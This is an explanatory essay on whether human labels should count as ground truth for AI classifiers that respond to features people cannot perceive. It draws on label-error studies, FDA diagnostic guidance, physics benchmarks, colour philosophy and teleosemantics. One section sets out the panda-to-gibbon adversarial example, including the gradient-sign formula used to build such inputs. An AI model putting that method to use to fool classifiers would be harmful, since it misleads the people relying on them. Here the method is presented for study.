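# Human judgement as the standard for AI errors on features people cannot perceive

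## What counts as an error when people and a machine disagree

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs the name of a category, such as "panda" or "tumour". To build one, engineers collect many pictures, have people label each with a category, and run a learning procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match those labels. The engineers do not write the program's rules themselves. The program comes to depend on features, meaning any patterns in the input that help to tell cases apart. Nothing in the procedure restricts it to features that people use or can see.

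An image classifier and a person usually give the same answer for the same picture. Sometimes they differ, and the person can find nothing in the picture to explain why. The classifier may have made a mistake, or it may have detected something real that people miss. The common practice is to count the human answer as correct, which rarely causes problems when the task is naming animals in photographs. The practice is much less reliable when the disputed feature is one people cannot perceive, because the human judges cannot see the evidence.

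When we say here that a machine "perceives" something, we mean only that it discriminates, or responds differently to different inputs, as a smoke alarm does. The word leaves open whether the machine experiences anything. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC take a similar precaution in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The document uses words like "understanding" and "learning" throughout, and describes robots that "perceive" their surroundings, but its introduction disclaims any intention to anthropomorphise.

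### The world, the label and the output

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Whether the breast contains a cancer is a fact, *z*. A radiologist looks at the image and records a judgement, the label *y*, and a classifier processes the same image and produces an output, *ŷ*. People use the word "error" for a difference between any two of these. The machine departs from human judgement when *ŷ* differs from *y*, and it gets the patient's condition wrong when *ŷ* differs from *z*. The radiologist can be wrong too. If *ŷ* matches *z* but *y* does not, the machine is right about the patient but is still counted as mistaken when judged against *y*.

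Engineers call the label "ground truth", which makes the gap between the label and the real-world value easy to overlook. ISO/IEC define the term as the value attached to an item of labelled data, and note that it need not correspond to the real-world value. Moore and Toumpanakis point out in *Ground truth*, an entry in the online reference work Radiopaedia, that in radiology ground truth sometimes rests on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on the opinion of experienced radiologists. A biopsy can contradict everyone who looked at the scan, but a second radiologist's opinion only adds another human label, *y*.

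A more neutral term is "reference standard", which means whatever someone scores a judgement against, whether that is a human label, a measurement or a later event. Two studies may both report that a classifier is "94% accurate", but the figures mean different things if one study scored the classifier against opinions and the other against biopsies.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called weights. Given a picture *x*, the network computes a probability for every category. A loss function then measures the mismatch with the label as a single number, commonly −log *p*(*y*|*x*), the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled category. If the label is "panda", the loss is about 0.01 when the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.99, and 2.3 when it gives a probability of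 0.1. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the engineers run the network on pictures they had held back and report the share for which *ŷ* ≠ *y*. Neither the training nor the score uses *z*.

Campolo's *Loss* (2025), a history of the idea of error in statistics and computing, traces how this came about. Astronomers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had many conflicting measurements of a star's position and wanted to find the true one. They treated error as the distance between a measurement and the unknown true position, and they learned to combine measurements so that the errors largely cancelled. Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, and in a later report he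 redefined error as the difference between the "obtained" response and the "desired" one, which somebody has supplied in advance. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik later called whoever supplies the desired responses the "supervisor", and defined loss as the discrepancy between the supervisor's responses and the machine's.

Campolo describes the change as a shift from uncertainty about facts towards norms of behaviour, which fits the present problem well. An astronomer could always suspect the measurements, but Vapnik's scheme does not question the supervisor's answers, and the arithmetic works equally well whether they are true or false. Campolo quotes a well-known result on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The network's error rates, 37.5% for its first guess and 17.0% when any of five guesses could count, measure how often its guesses disagreed with the labels.

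How far are the labels from the world? In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers ran an algorithm over ten widely used test sets to flag suspicious labels, and then had people check the flagged items. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Simple arithmetic gives the consequence. The machine's true error rate can differ from its measured one by no more than the rate of wrong labels:

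|P(*ŷ* ≠ *y*) − P(*ŷ* ≠ *z*)| ≤ P(*y* ≠ *z*)

Human labels work well enough for measuring the error of machines much worse than people, but poorly for machines about as good as people. Suppose 3.3% of the labels are wrong. A classifier with a measured error of 37.5% then has a true error between 34.2% and 40.8%, so the wrong labels matter little. If its measured error is 3.3%, its true error could be anywhere from zero to 6.6%.

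The 3.3% is also limited to mistakes that a person can recognise by looking, because people checked the flagged labels by looking at the items. A label that is wrong because of something nobody can see would have passed the check.

### The panda, the gibbon and the definition of a mistake

The best-known disagreement between people and a classifier is over a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, had classified as "panda". People see no change, but GoogLeNet went from 57.7% confidence in "panda" to 99.3% confidence in "gibbon", according to the caption reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview of the technique for radiology.

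The pattern is not random. The researchers computed how the loss would change with each number in the picture, and moved every number by the same tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction raised the loss:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* the picture and *y* its label. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small steps matter because there are so many of them. If a unit multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the pattern raises the sum by *εmn*. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and their *ε* of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5, although each input moves by less than one per cent of its range.

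Almost everyone agrees that "gibbon" is a mistake, but the reason it counts as one is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued from the precision of digital images, without mentioning human eyesight. These images often store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. The researchers reasoned that a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision, because the camera could not have recorded them and they cannot be evidence about the animal. This is a good argument, but it covers only very small changes. In the same paper, they altered handwritten digits with an *ε* of 0.25, far above that threshold, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. They justified this larger change on the grounds that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", and also relied on human judgement, since people read the altered digits without difficulty.

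Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, but they have not agreed on a definition. Early usage stressed that people could not tell the altered picture from the original. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, rejects that definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* and prefers to apply the term to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, with error measured against "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Goodfellow notes that people fall for optical illusions and that a machine might one day be harder to fool than they are.

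Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adopt the same definition and argue for it. They wanted to test whether an adversarial example could fool humans, which would be impossible if the term meant an input on which the output departs from human judgement. They also give an example where the standard is clearly independent of human judgement, since whether a number is prime does not depend on a hurried person's guess.

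The correct answer is harder to define for pictures than for primes, as both papers acknowledge. Elsayed and colleagues observe that a picture with a pattern added to it is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so its true category is difficult to define. They therefore count a classifier as wrong when its output differs from the label a person gave to the unaltered picture. Goodfellow describes this approach as normal practice in the field. Having people label every altered picture is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearest labelled picture and keep the change small enough that the category should stay the same.

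So the definition refers to truth, but the scoring relies on human labels. This causes no problem for the panda, since nobody thinks that a change too small for a camera to store turns one animal into another, and the altered picture can keep the original's label. But a picture that nobody has altered has no earlier, trusted version to copy a label from. If the machine responds to a feature in it that people have missed, the only human label available comes from people who did not see that feature.

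### Scoring against an imperfect standard

Medicine has dealt with this situation for longer than computer science has, because new diagnostic tests often compete with older tests that are also unreliable. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, uses "reference standard" in a stricter sense than the one above, to mean the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. Its worked example has 220 imaginary subjects, 51 of whom have the condition.

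| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **New test positive** | 44 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| **New test negative** | 7 (false negatives) | 168 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a positive result for a subject who does not have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of subjects with the condition who test positive, here 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of subjects without the condition who test negative, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%.

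When a new test is compared with something less than a reference standard, such as an older test, FDA advises against using these words. It recommends that investigators report only "agreement", because a disagreement does not show that the new test is wrong. In the same example, the 220 subjects also take an older test. The two tests disagree on 9 subjects, and the new test is right about 8 of them. The tests agree on the other 211, but both are wrong about 7 of those.

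If the older test is a human reader and the new one is a classifier, the classifier makes 9 errors in 220 cases when scored against the reader. It actually makes 8. The totals are close, but only one case is an error by both counts. Eight of the nine apparent errors are correct results, and seven of the eight real errors are in cases where the reader and the classifier agree. An engineer who trained the classifier to fix the nine apparent errors would mostly be teaching it to repeat the reader's mistakes.

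Sending only the disputed cases to a better judge is also not enough. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and warns against using it to revise the scores, because it never checks the cases where both tests gave the same wrong answer. Revising the scores this way can only raise the apparent agreement, and would raise it even if the judge decided by coin flip.

### Corrections that people can check

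In physics, AI has recently been right on several problems where the human answer was wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49. The first count was lower because the team had marked Astra wrong on several problems where its answer differed from the expert's. When the experts rechecked their solutions to these problems, they found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

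Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They had physicists review answers marked wrong on six sets of test problems and decide whether the fault lay with the model, the grading program, or the problem or its official solution. On the three sets drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. On a set of problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 items and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading procedure, so most of its measured error had come from disagreeing with a faulty key.

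For the three sets behind the figure of 4 in 152, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, which is the one-sided selection that the FDA warns about. They would have missed any answer marked correct because it matched a wrong key. The figure is therefore good evidence of where the apparent errors came from, but little evidence of how often the model is wrong overall.

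These corrections were possible because a physicist can redo a calculation. The machine's answer gave the experts a reason to look again, and they could then find the slip in their own algebra without having to trust the machine. This kind of check is not possible for a feature that people cannot perceive. If a classifier reports an early sign of cancer where a radiologist sees nothing, she can re-examine the image as often as she likes and will still see nothing, whether or not the sign is there. A later diagnosis might settle the matter, but still nobody would have seen what the classifier responded to.

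## Deciding whether human judgement defines the right answer

A person who disagrees with a classifier may be mistaken, but for some properties, human responses determine which answer is correct. If everyone finds a joke funny, no instrument could show that it isn't. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. Cutter, in *Unknowable Color Facts*, uses the term for properties of external objects whose presence depends on perceivers' subjective responses. The presence of a response-independent property, such as weight, does not depend on how anyone responds to the object.

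Definitions of response-dependent properties usually take this form:

*x* is *F* if and only if *x* is disposed to produce response *R* in perceivers *P* under conditions *C*.

The definition makes the human responses of *P* in *C* the standard, so a rater who is half asleep can still be wrong about whether a joke is funny. A machine is wrong whenever its output differs from the response that *P* would have in *C*. A feature that people cannot perceive may help the machine predict that response, but it cannot make a different output right.

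### Four questions about pictures

A rough way to classify a property is to imagine that everyone's responses change while the thing itself stays the same. If the right answer would change too, the property is response-dependent.

Whether a face looks sad passes this test easily. If people came to read a certain mouth shape as calm, faces with that mouth would no longer look sad. If a classifier detects a faint pattern in the pixels and outputs "looks sad" for a face that everyone finds cheerful, it is wrong, even if the pattern is real. Whether the person in the photograph *is* sad is a separate question. People hide their feelings, so the classifier could be right about this and every onlooker wrong. Collections of labelled faces make the two questions easy to confuse, because the labels are words like "sadness" and the raters see only the picture.

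In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw the dress as blue and black and others as white and gold. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues to the lighting, so viewers who assume the dress is in bluish shadow see white and gold, and those who assume it is under yellowish light see blue and black. The dress was actually blue and black, so a classifier that outputs "white and gold" is wrong about the fabric but right about how the photograph looks to many people. Neither description fits the pixel values well, since the pixels are mostly pale blue and brown.

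Whether two lines are equal in length does not depend on how people see them. If everyone began to see one as longer, a ruler would still give the same reading. The presence of a tumour does not depend on human judgement either, since the tumour would keep growing even if every radiologist missed it. People decide what distinguishes a cancer from a harmless growth, but once they have done so, their impressions of a scan do not determine which one a patient has. A radiologist's opinion is evidence of which it is, and sometimes the best evidence available.

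### The true blue puzzle

People who disagreed about the colour of the dress in the photograph could settle it by looking at the dress itself. But people keep disagreeing about some colours no matter how good the viewing conditions are, and philosophers have used these cases to question whether colour is response-dependent.

The philosopher Michael Tye gave the best-known example in 2006, and *True Colors*, by Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin, describes it in order to criticise Tye's answer. John and Jane, who both pass the standard tests of colour vision, look at the same coloured chip in good light. To John it looks "true blue", meaning blue with no tinge of any other colour. To Jane it looks blue tinged with green. It seems that nothing can be both, so at least one of them is mistaken, unless colours are more complicated than they appear. Such differences can be larger. According to *Locating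 the Unique Hues*, which draws on measurements by Schefrin and Werner, a light that looks pure green to some people with normal vision looks pure blue to others.

Tye holds that either John or Jane is mistaken, and considers two explanations. The first is that one of their visual systems does not work as evolution shaped it to. Tye doubts this, because colour vision did not evolve against any single background or in any single kind of light. Tye prefers the explanation that evolution equipped people to detect broad colours such as blue, which mattered for survival, but not fine shades such as true blue. On this view, John and Jane are both right that the chip is blue, and one of them is right about the shade by luck, though we may never know which.

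Cohen and colleagues reply that people with normal vision disagree about the broad colours too. In a study by Malkoc, Kay and Webster, people sorted 34 colour samples into eight categories. Seven of the samples were each called blue by at least one person, but only two of the seven reached 80% agreement, and for each of the seven, someone chose a different broad category. Cohen and colleagues add that vague vocabulary does not explain this, because similar differences appear when people match colours without naming them, and researchers have traced these to inherited variation in the pigments of the eye.

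Tye answered that a person who sees an orange surface as red does not see anything that isn't there. Orange is both reddish and yellowish, and this person sees the red but misses the yellow. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"*, point out that someone who misses the yellow in an orange surface is not a reliable detector of yellow or of orange. Tye's preferred explanation needs normal observers to be reliable about these colours, so the objection succeeds. It removes one account of how John or Jane could be wrong, but it does not show that both are right.

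In *Truest blue*, Byrne and Hilbert (2007) see no puzzle. If the chip is true blue, John sees it correctly and Jane does not, and the same reasoning implies that people often misperceive fine shades. In *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, Byrne and Hilbert (2017) compare the case to a disagreement about whether a picture is hanging crookedly. People do not usually conclude from such a disagreement that both parties are right, or that the picture hangs at no particular angle.

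Cohen and colleagues ask what makes John's experience the accurate one. Byrne and Hilbert answer that the chip is true blue and looks true blue to John. Cohen and colleagues think this merely restates the question. Byrne and Hilbert think nothing further needs explaining unless someone first shows that there is a problem with chips having definite shades.

The comparison with the picture has a limit, because anyone can check the picture with a spirit level. A spectrophotometer measures how much light the chip reflects at each wavelength, but the reading does not show which pattern of reflection counts as true blue. Byrne and Hilbert accept that nobody may ever know. Cutter argues that this should not count against their view in particular, because every major theory on which objects have colours implies some colour facts that we have no feasible way of knowing. Triplett (2007), in *Tye's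 Missing Shade of Blue*, argues instead that someone who believes in objective colours should conclude that there are no pure hues.

### Colours for each perceiver

Tye's three critics do not all agree on an alternative to his view. Hardin denies that physical objects are coloured, so on his view John and Jane are both mistaken. Cohen and McLaughlin hold that both are right, a position known as relationalism.

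Byrne and Hilbert, who reject relationalism, explain it by comparison with poison. A plant can be poisonous to a human and harmless to a deer without contradiction, because a thing is poisonous only relative to some creature. Relationalists say that the chip is likewise true blue for John in his circumstances and greenish blue for Jane in hers.

Byrne and Hilbert raise serious difficulties for this attractive way of treating disagreements between perceivers with different equipment. We can explain "poisonous to humans" without using the word "poisonous", by saying that eating the plant makes people ill. It is much harder to explain "blue for John" without using "blue". Saying that the chip looks blue to John does not help, because a relationalist has to specify "blue for whom", which makes the explanation circular.

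Another difficulty is that appearances depend on many conditions, including the surrounding objects and what the eye has just adapted to. If each difference in these conditions makes a different colour, then swapping a banana for an orange in a fruit bowl changes the colour of every other piece of fruit. Cohen replies that ordinary colour words refer to something broader, such as "yellow for normal perceivers in normal circumstances". But normal perceivers disagree about which lemons are pure yellow, so no lemon is pure yellow for normal perceivers. Anyone who calls a lemon pure yellow is then wrong, which is the result relationalism was supposed to avoid.

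This last objection matters for scoring a classifier, because the standard that human labels seem to provide is "the colour it looks to normal people". That standard works for tomatoes and emeralds, but when normal people disagree about the colour of a chip, it gives no answer until someone decides which people to ask.

### Animals and the limits of human colour

Anyone who treats colours as response-independent also has to explain why human eyes should be the ones that detect them. *Of Colors, Kestrels, Caterpillars, and Leaves* (Bradley and Tye, 2001) defines colour realism as the view that colours are mind-independent properties that cover the surfaces of objects or fill their volumes. It addresses Hardin's objection that people experience some hues, like red, as pure and others, like orange, as mixed, although nothing physical outside the nervous system corresponds to this division. Byrne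 and Hilbert describe Bradley and Tye's treatment as similar to their own, in which the visual system represents a surface as having certain proportions of a few physical quantities. On this account, an orange surface has a proportion of both the reddish and the yellowish quantities, whether or not anyone exists to see it.

Differences in colour vision between species make the realist's position harder to defend. Human eyes have three types of colour receptor, pigeons have at least four, cats have two, and some birds and insects respond to ultraviolet light. Allen (2009), in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, argues that it would be chauvinistic to treat human vision as the one that shows the true colours. If we had to pick one species as the standard, the pigeon might be a better choice because it perceives more kinds of colour.

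Allen argues that we do not have to choose, because one surface can have a human colour and a pigeon colour at once. A thing cannot be both round and square, but it can be both square and heavy, because shape and weight are different kinds of property. Human and pigeon colours may also differ in kind. In experiments by Wright and Cummings, pigeons treated light on either side of 540 nanometres as completely different in hue, whereas people see greenish yellow there and no boundary. The circle of human hues also has no gap for an extra hue. Unlike a relationalist, Allen can say that the surface had both colours all along, and that each visual system picks out some of the surface's properties.

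A logical point in Allen's argument applies directly to machines. A leaf that does not look green to a pigeon does not necessarily look *not green* to it, because the pigeon may have no perception of human green. Similarly, if a classifier has no category for green and sorts leaves by some other feature, its output does not contradict a person who calls them green. The two conflict only if they are incompatible answers to the same question.

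### A machine that separates shades people match

Two paint samples can look identical under a shop's lights even though they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. Colour scientists call such pairs metamers. Suppose a camera records thirty narrow bands of wavelength, and a program using its data outputs "different colours" for a pair that everyone in the shop sees as matching. Has the program made an error?

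If a sample's colour is just how it looks to people in the shop, the samples are the same colour and the program is wrong. A relationalist would say that they are the same colour for those people in that light. Whether they also differ in colour for the program depends on whether the program counts as a perceiver. Cohen explains looking red in terms of causing an experience of red, so on that account nothing would have a colour for a program that only tells samples apart. On Tye's view, the customers' agreement is weak evidence that the samples are the same colour, because human vision did not evolve to be reliable about fine shades.

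In *Color realism redux*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) allow both the customers and the program to be right. On their account, human vision detects types of reflectance, and each type includes many different ways of reflecting light. The customers see correctly that both samples belong to one type. Byrne and Hilbert say this is compatible with every difference in reflectance being a difference in colour, and the program has picked up such a difference.

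Watkins and Shech (2025) give the program its strongest support in *Into the Rabbit Hole*. They argue that if an observer sees a colour difference between two objects, and the way the objects affect light explains it, calling the experience an illusion would be absurd. Their argument concerns observers who see, so applying it to a program is a further step, but their reason is physical and holds equally well for a camera.

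All these philosophers could agree that the samples reflect light differently and that the program responds to the difference. They disagree about whether it is a difference in *colour*. An engineer can therefore avoid most of the dispute by training the program to report reflectance and checking it with a spectrophotometer. None of the theories supports concluding that the samples are physically the same just because people cannot tell them apart.

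The program's other answers are still open to doubt. Morrison's *Perceptual Variation and Structuralism* distinguishes two senses of "accurate" perception. Pigeons perceive more specific shades than people do, so their perceptions are more informative, but they can still misrepresent the object. Similarly, a program that sorts paint into a million classes may put a sample in the wrong one. If the program outputs "true blue", the dispute between John and Jane returns, and the extra wavelength bands do not settle it.

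### Illusions and the ruler

Length doesn't have these complications, so visual illusions about length give the clearest cases in which a machine can disagree with nearly everyone and be right. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short strokes, which fold back like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. Most people see the line with the outward strokes as longer. A program that measures the lines in the image file and outputs "equal" disagrees with them, and a ruler confirms that the program is right.

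Vision scientists already reason this way about people. In the Zöllner illusion, short slanting strokes across parallel lines make the lines look as if they are not parallel. Byrne and Hilbert observe that scientists who study it try to explain why the visual system makes an error. Calling it an error makes sense only if the visual system is estimating something about the lines themselves. Watkins and Shech mention a similar effect with brightness, in which two identical grey squares look different because one is on a lighter background.

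Collecting more human judgements does not help here. If people's mistakes are independent, a majority vote will tend to cancel them, but an illusion pushes most people in the same direction. Nearly all of a thousand raters could agree that the second Müller-Lyer line is longer, and a test set labelled with their answers would penalise the program for being correct. Other shared errors are less noticeable than those caused by illusion figures. Cutter cites experiments in which people systematically misjudge the size of angles, depending on the angles' orientation.

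The wording of the question matters as much as it did for the sad face. "Equal" is the right answer to "Which line is longer?", which is about the lines, but the wrong answer to "Which line looks longer?", which is about how people see them. A surveyor needs a machine that answers the first question, while someone who designs road signs may want one that answers the second.

A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, may output "equal" for the Müller-Lyer figure because it compared the lines or because it reproduced what textbooks say about a famous picture. A tester can distinguish the two by redrawing the figure so that the line with the spreading strokes is a fifth longer. A model that compares the lines will then answer that this line is longer, while a model that relies on the textbook answer will still output "equal". The tester also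 needs the original figure to find out whether a model is subject to the illusion, because in the altered figure the line that looks longer to people is in fact longer.

### Whose judgement counts

Even if human judgement defines the right answer, someone still has to specify whose judgement counts. The colour literature offers little help. Byrne and Hilbert report that Cohen considers two ways to pick out the normal perceiver, by majority or by a standard observer that an international commission defined in 1931. They agree with Cohen that neither shows who sees a colour chip correctly. Machine learning practitioners usually take the majority vote of their raters. How much disagreement this hides depends on what the raters are judging.

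In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with people on two sets of pictures. The first set has 3,572 small grey photographs of faces. Up to ten people labelled each one, choosing from eight expressions. The second has 10,000 tiny colour photographs of objects and animals. For each of these, 51 people chose from ten categories, such as "deer" and "ship". Singh and Pakrashi found 1,195 face pictures (33.5%) and 5,044 object and animal pictures (50.4%) on which all eight classifiers gave the same answer but people were divided.

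Singh and Pakrashi regard these pictures as a critical failure, since the classifiers' agreement hides an ambiguity that people notice. The totals misleadingly make the problem look worse for objects than for faces. A single dissenter was enough for a picture to count as dividing people, and the objects had at least five times as many raters. Suppose that every rater slips at random on 2% of pictures, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. The chance that 51 raters all agree on a perfectly clear picture is then 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, so about 64% of such pictures would have at least one dissenter. The actual share of object pictures with a dissenter was 64.4%. Random slips could account for much of that total, but not all of it, because the dissenting votes tended to fall on related categories, such as "horse" for a deer.

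The same slips would produce a dissenter on at most 18% of the faces, and people actually differed on 72% of them. Singh and Pakrashi also measured the *amount* of disagreement, with a score based on the share *pᵢ* of raters who chose each of the *K* available labels:

*H* = −(1/log *K*) Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all the labels. It averaged 0.075 for the objects, which is about the score when 49 of 51 people choose one label and the other two both choose another. For the faces it averaged 0.247, which is about the score when eight of ten people choose one label and the other two both choose another.

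These disagreements also mean different things for objects and for faces. A blurred photograph of a deer still shows a deer, so the people who labelled it "horse" were wrong. The eight classifiers were usually right when they agreed on an object that divided people, with most of them wrong in only 8 of the 5,044 cases. With the faces, most of the classifiers departed from the reference label in 103 of the 1,195 cases, but that label was the most common human answer. If five of ten raters choose "sadness", four choose "neutral" and one chooses "fear", a classifier that outputs "neutral" counts as mistaken even though four raters agree with it.

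If the question is how a face looks to people, the most complete answer is the whole distribution of votes. A classifier that gives "sadness" a probability of 0.99 for that face matches the majority but misdescribes how people respond. Singh and Pakrashi trained their classifiers on a single label for each picture, which for the faces was the majority's choice. A single label does not record disagreement, and they point out that such training should be expected to produce confident agreement.

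For a response-independent property, a divided vote means that the evidence is weak or the raters are unreliable. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the majority opinion of five radiologists as the correct answer for each of 500 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists matched this answer about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, and about 63% of the time when only three of the five had. The lower figure is close to what we should expect, because if each radiologist has a 60% chance of choosing the majority's answer, another radiologist of the same kind will score about 60%, however skilled they all are. When only two experts are consulted and they disagree, a random choice between their answers will always match one of them.

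The effect can reverse a comparison between people and machines. Among other findings, the radiologists had to report whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Elangovan and colleagues scored this with a measure called F1, which is 1 when a reader finds every device and reports none that is absent. On the X-rays where all five radiologists had agreed, the other three scored 0.98, far ahead of the AI models. Where the five had split three to two, the other three scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. The score on these X-rays only measures agreement with a narrow majority, so it doesn't show that the models were better at finding devices in difficult images. Whether a patient has a pacemaker is a fact that someone could check by examining the patient.

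## Finding a standard for a system with no evolutionary history

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past it. Usually it catches an insect, but if an experimenter rolls a pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Most people would call this a mistake, but it is hard to say why. The frog's eyes and nerves worked exactly as they do when it catches a fly, and nobody gave it a label to match. Philosophers who think the frog is wrong usually appeal to what its visual system evolved to do. Image classifiers did not evolve, so this explanation works for them only if something else can take the place of evolution.

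### How biological function makes error possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why a brain state can't simply represent, or be about, whatever causes it. If it did, nobody could misperceive anything, because whatever triggered a state would be part of what it represents. Suppose cats cause a certain state in someone's brain, and one evening a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street causes it too. The state would then represent "cats or crumpled paper", so the person would be right about the paper. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

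Biological function can provide a standard for error, because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. On the most widely held definition, a trait's function is the past effect that led natural selection to preserve it, so a damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Theories that explain misperception this way are called teleosemantic, and three of them give different accounts of the frog.

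Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if P(*C*|*R*) = 1 in the normal background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells, and would stop doing so if squirrels began ringing them too. A state can keep the function of indicating something after it has stopped doing so reliably, so it can misrepresent.

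Dretske applied this to ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards, where the oxygen kills them. The bacteria have misperceived if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured the magnets for doing both, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field. The frog's case is similar, because it finds food by responding to small dark things.

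Ruth Millikan resolves this by looking at what uses the state. The frog's visual signal guides the system that catches prey. In the past, that system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal represents frog food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. The signal didn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to keep frogs fed.

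Karen Neander looks at what *produces* the state. Natural selection can preserve only a sensitivity that some animals had, and no frog's eyes ever responded to nutritional value. They responded to things that were small, dark and moving, which helped because such things were often food. On Neander's account the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet. The frog's eyes also respond to the light that an insect reflects, but Neander holds that the signal does not represent this light, because responding to it was only a means of responding to the insect. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when one with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

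Paul Pietroski uses an imaginary species, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and the kimu do not represent red at all. Pietroski thinks this cannot be right, since a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that the kimu do not represent red, but on Neander's theory the state does represent red.

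*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no proposed solution to this problem is convincing. The disagreement may matter less than it seems for judging errors, because a biologist could want to know both whether the frog's eyes worked, which is Neander's standard, and whether the signal was useful for catching food, which is Millikan's. The difficulty comes from expecting evolutionary history to determine a single standard.

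### When normal perception is always wrong

Function-based theories have more trouble with errors that healthy perceivers make every time. *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception* (Rubner, 2023) describes experiments by Nundy and colleagues in which people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. Where they set the line suggested that they saw angles of 30° as about 33°, and angles of about 150° as about 147°. In another experiment, people judged ellipses to be circles when the height was 13% less than the width.

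Suppose 30° angles have normally triggered a certain visual state throughout human evolution. A theory based on normal causes then seems to imply that the state represents 30°. If so, people see the angle correctly, and vision scientists are mistaken to look for an error. But the same misjudgement of angles underlies the Zöllner illusion, where people's error can be confirmed with a ruler.

Rubner proposes to repair the theories by allowing a state to represent 33° even if 33° angles never normally cause it, provided that something within a margin of error of 33° does. The repair also requires an explanation of why the visual system ended up with a near miss instead of an exact match. This preserves the idea that people misperceive angles, but makes the theory more complicated.

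Machines can have the same fault. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is consistent, so studying its normal behaviour would not reveal the error. Its reading of 72 is wrong because the manufacturer marked the dial in kilograms and the person weighs 70, and neither fact depends on an evolutionary history.

### Why people sort by green and not by grue

Evolution has also been used to explain why people rely on some features and ignore others. The problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". It means green when applied before some future time *t*, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two lead to different predictions for emeralds after *t*.

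"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time. But someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* and green afterwards) would have to define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", so "green" would seem artificial to them. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is already established in how they classify things, which might be an accident of history.

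W. V. Quine replied that green things look alike to people because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, and that an inborn sense of similarity with such a record deserves some trust. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this record gives only a pragmatic reason to start with the categories that come naturally. It does not show that other categories would fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the inborn sense of similarity.

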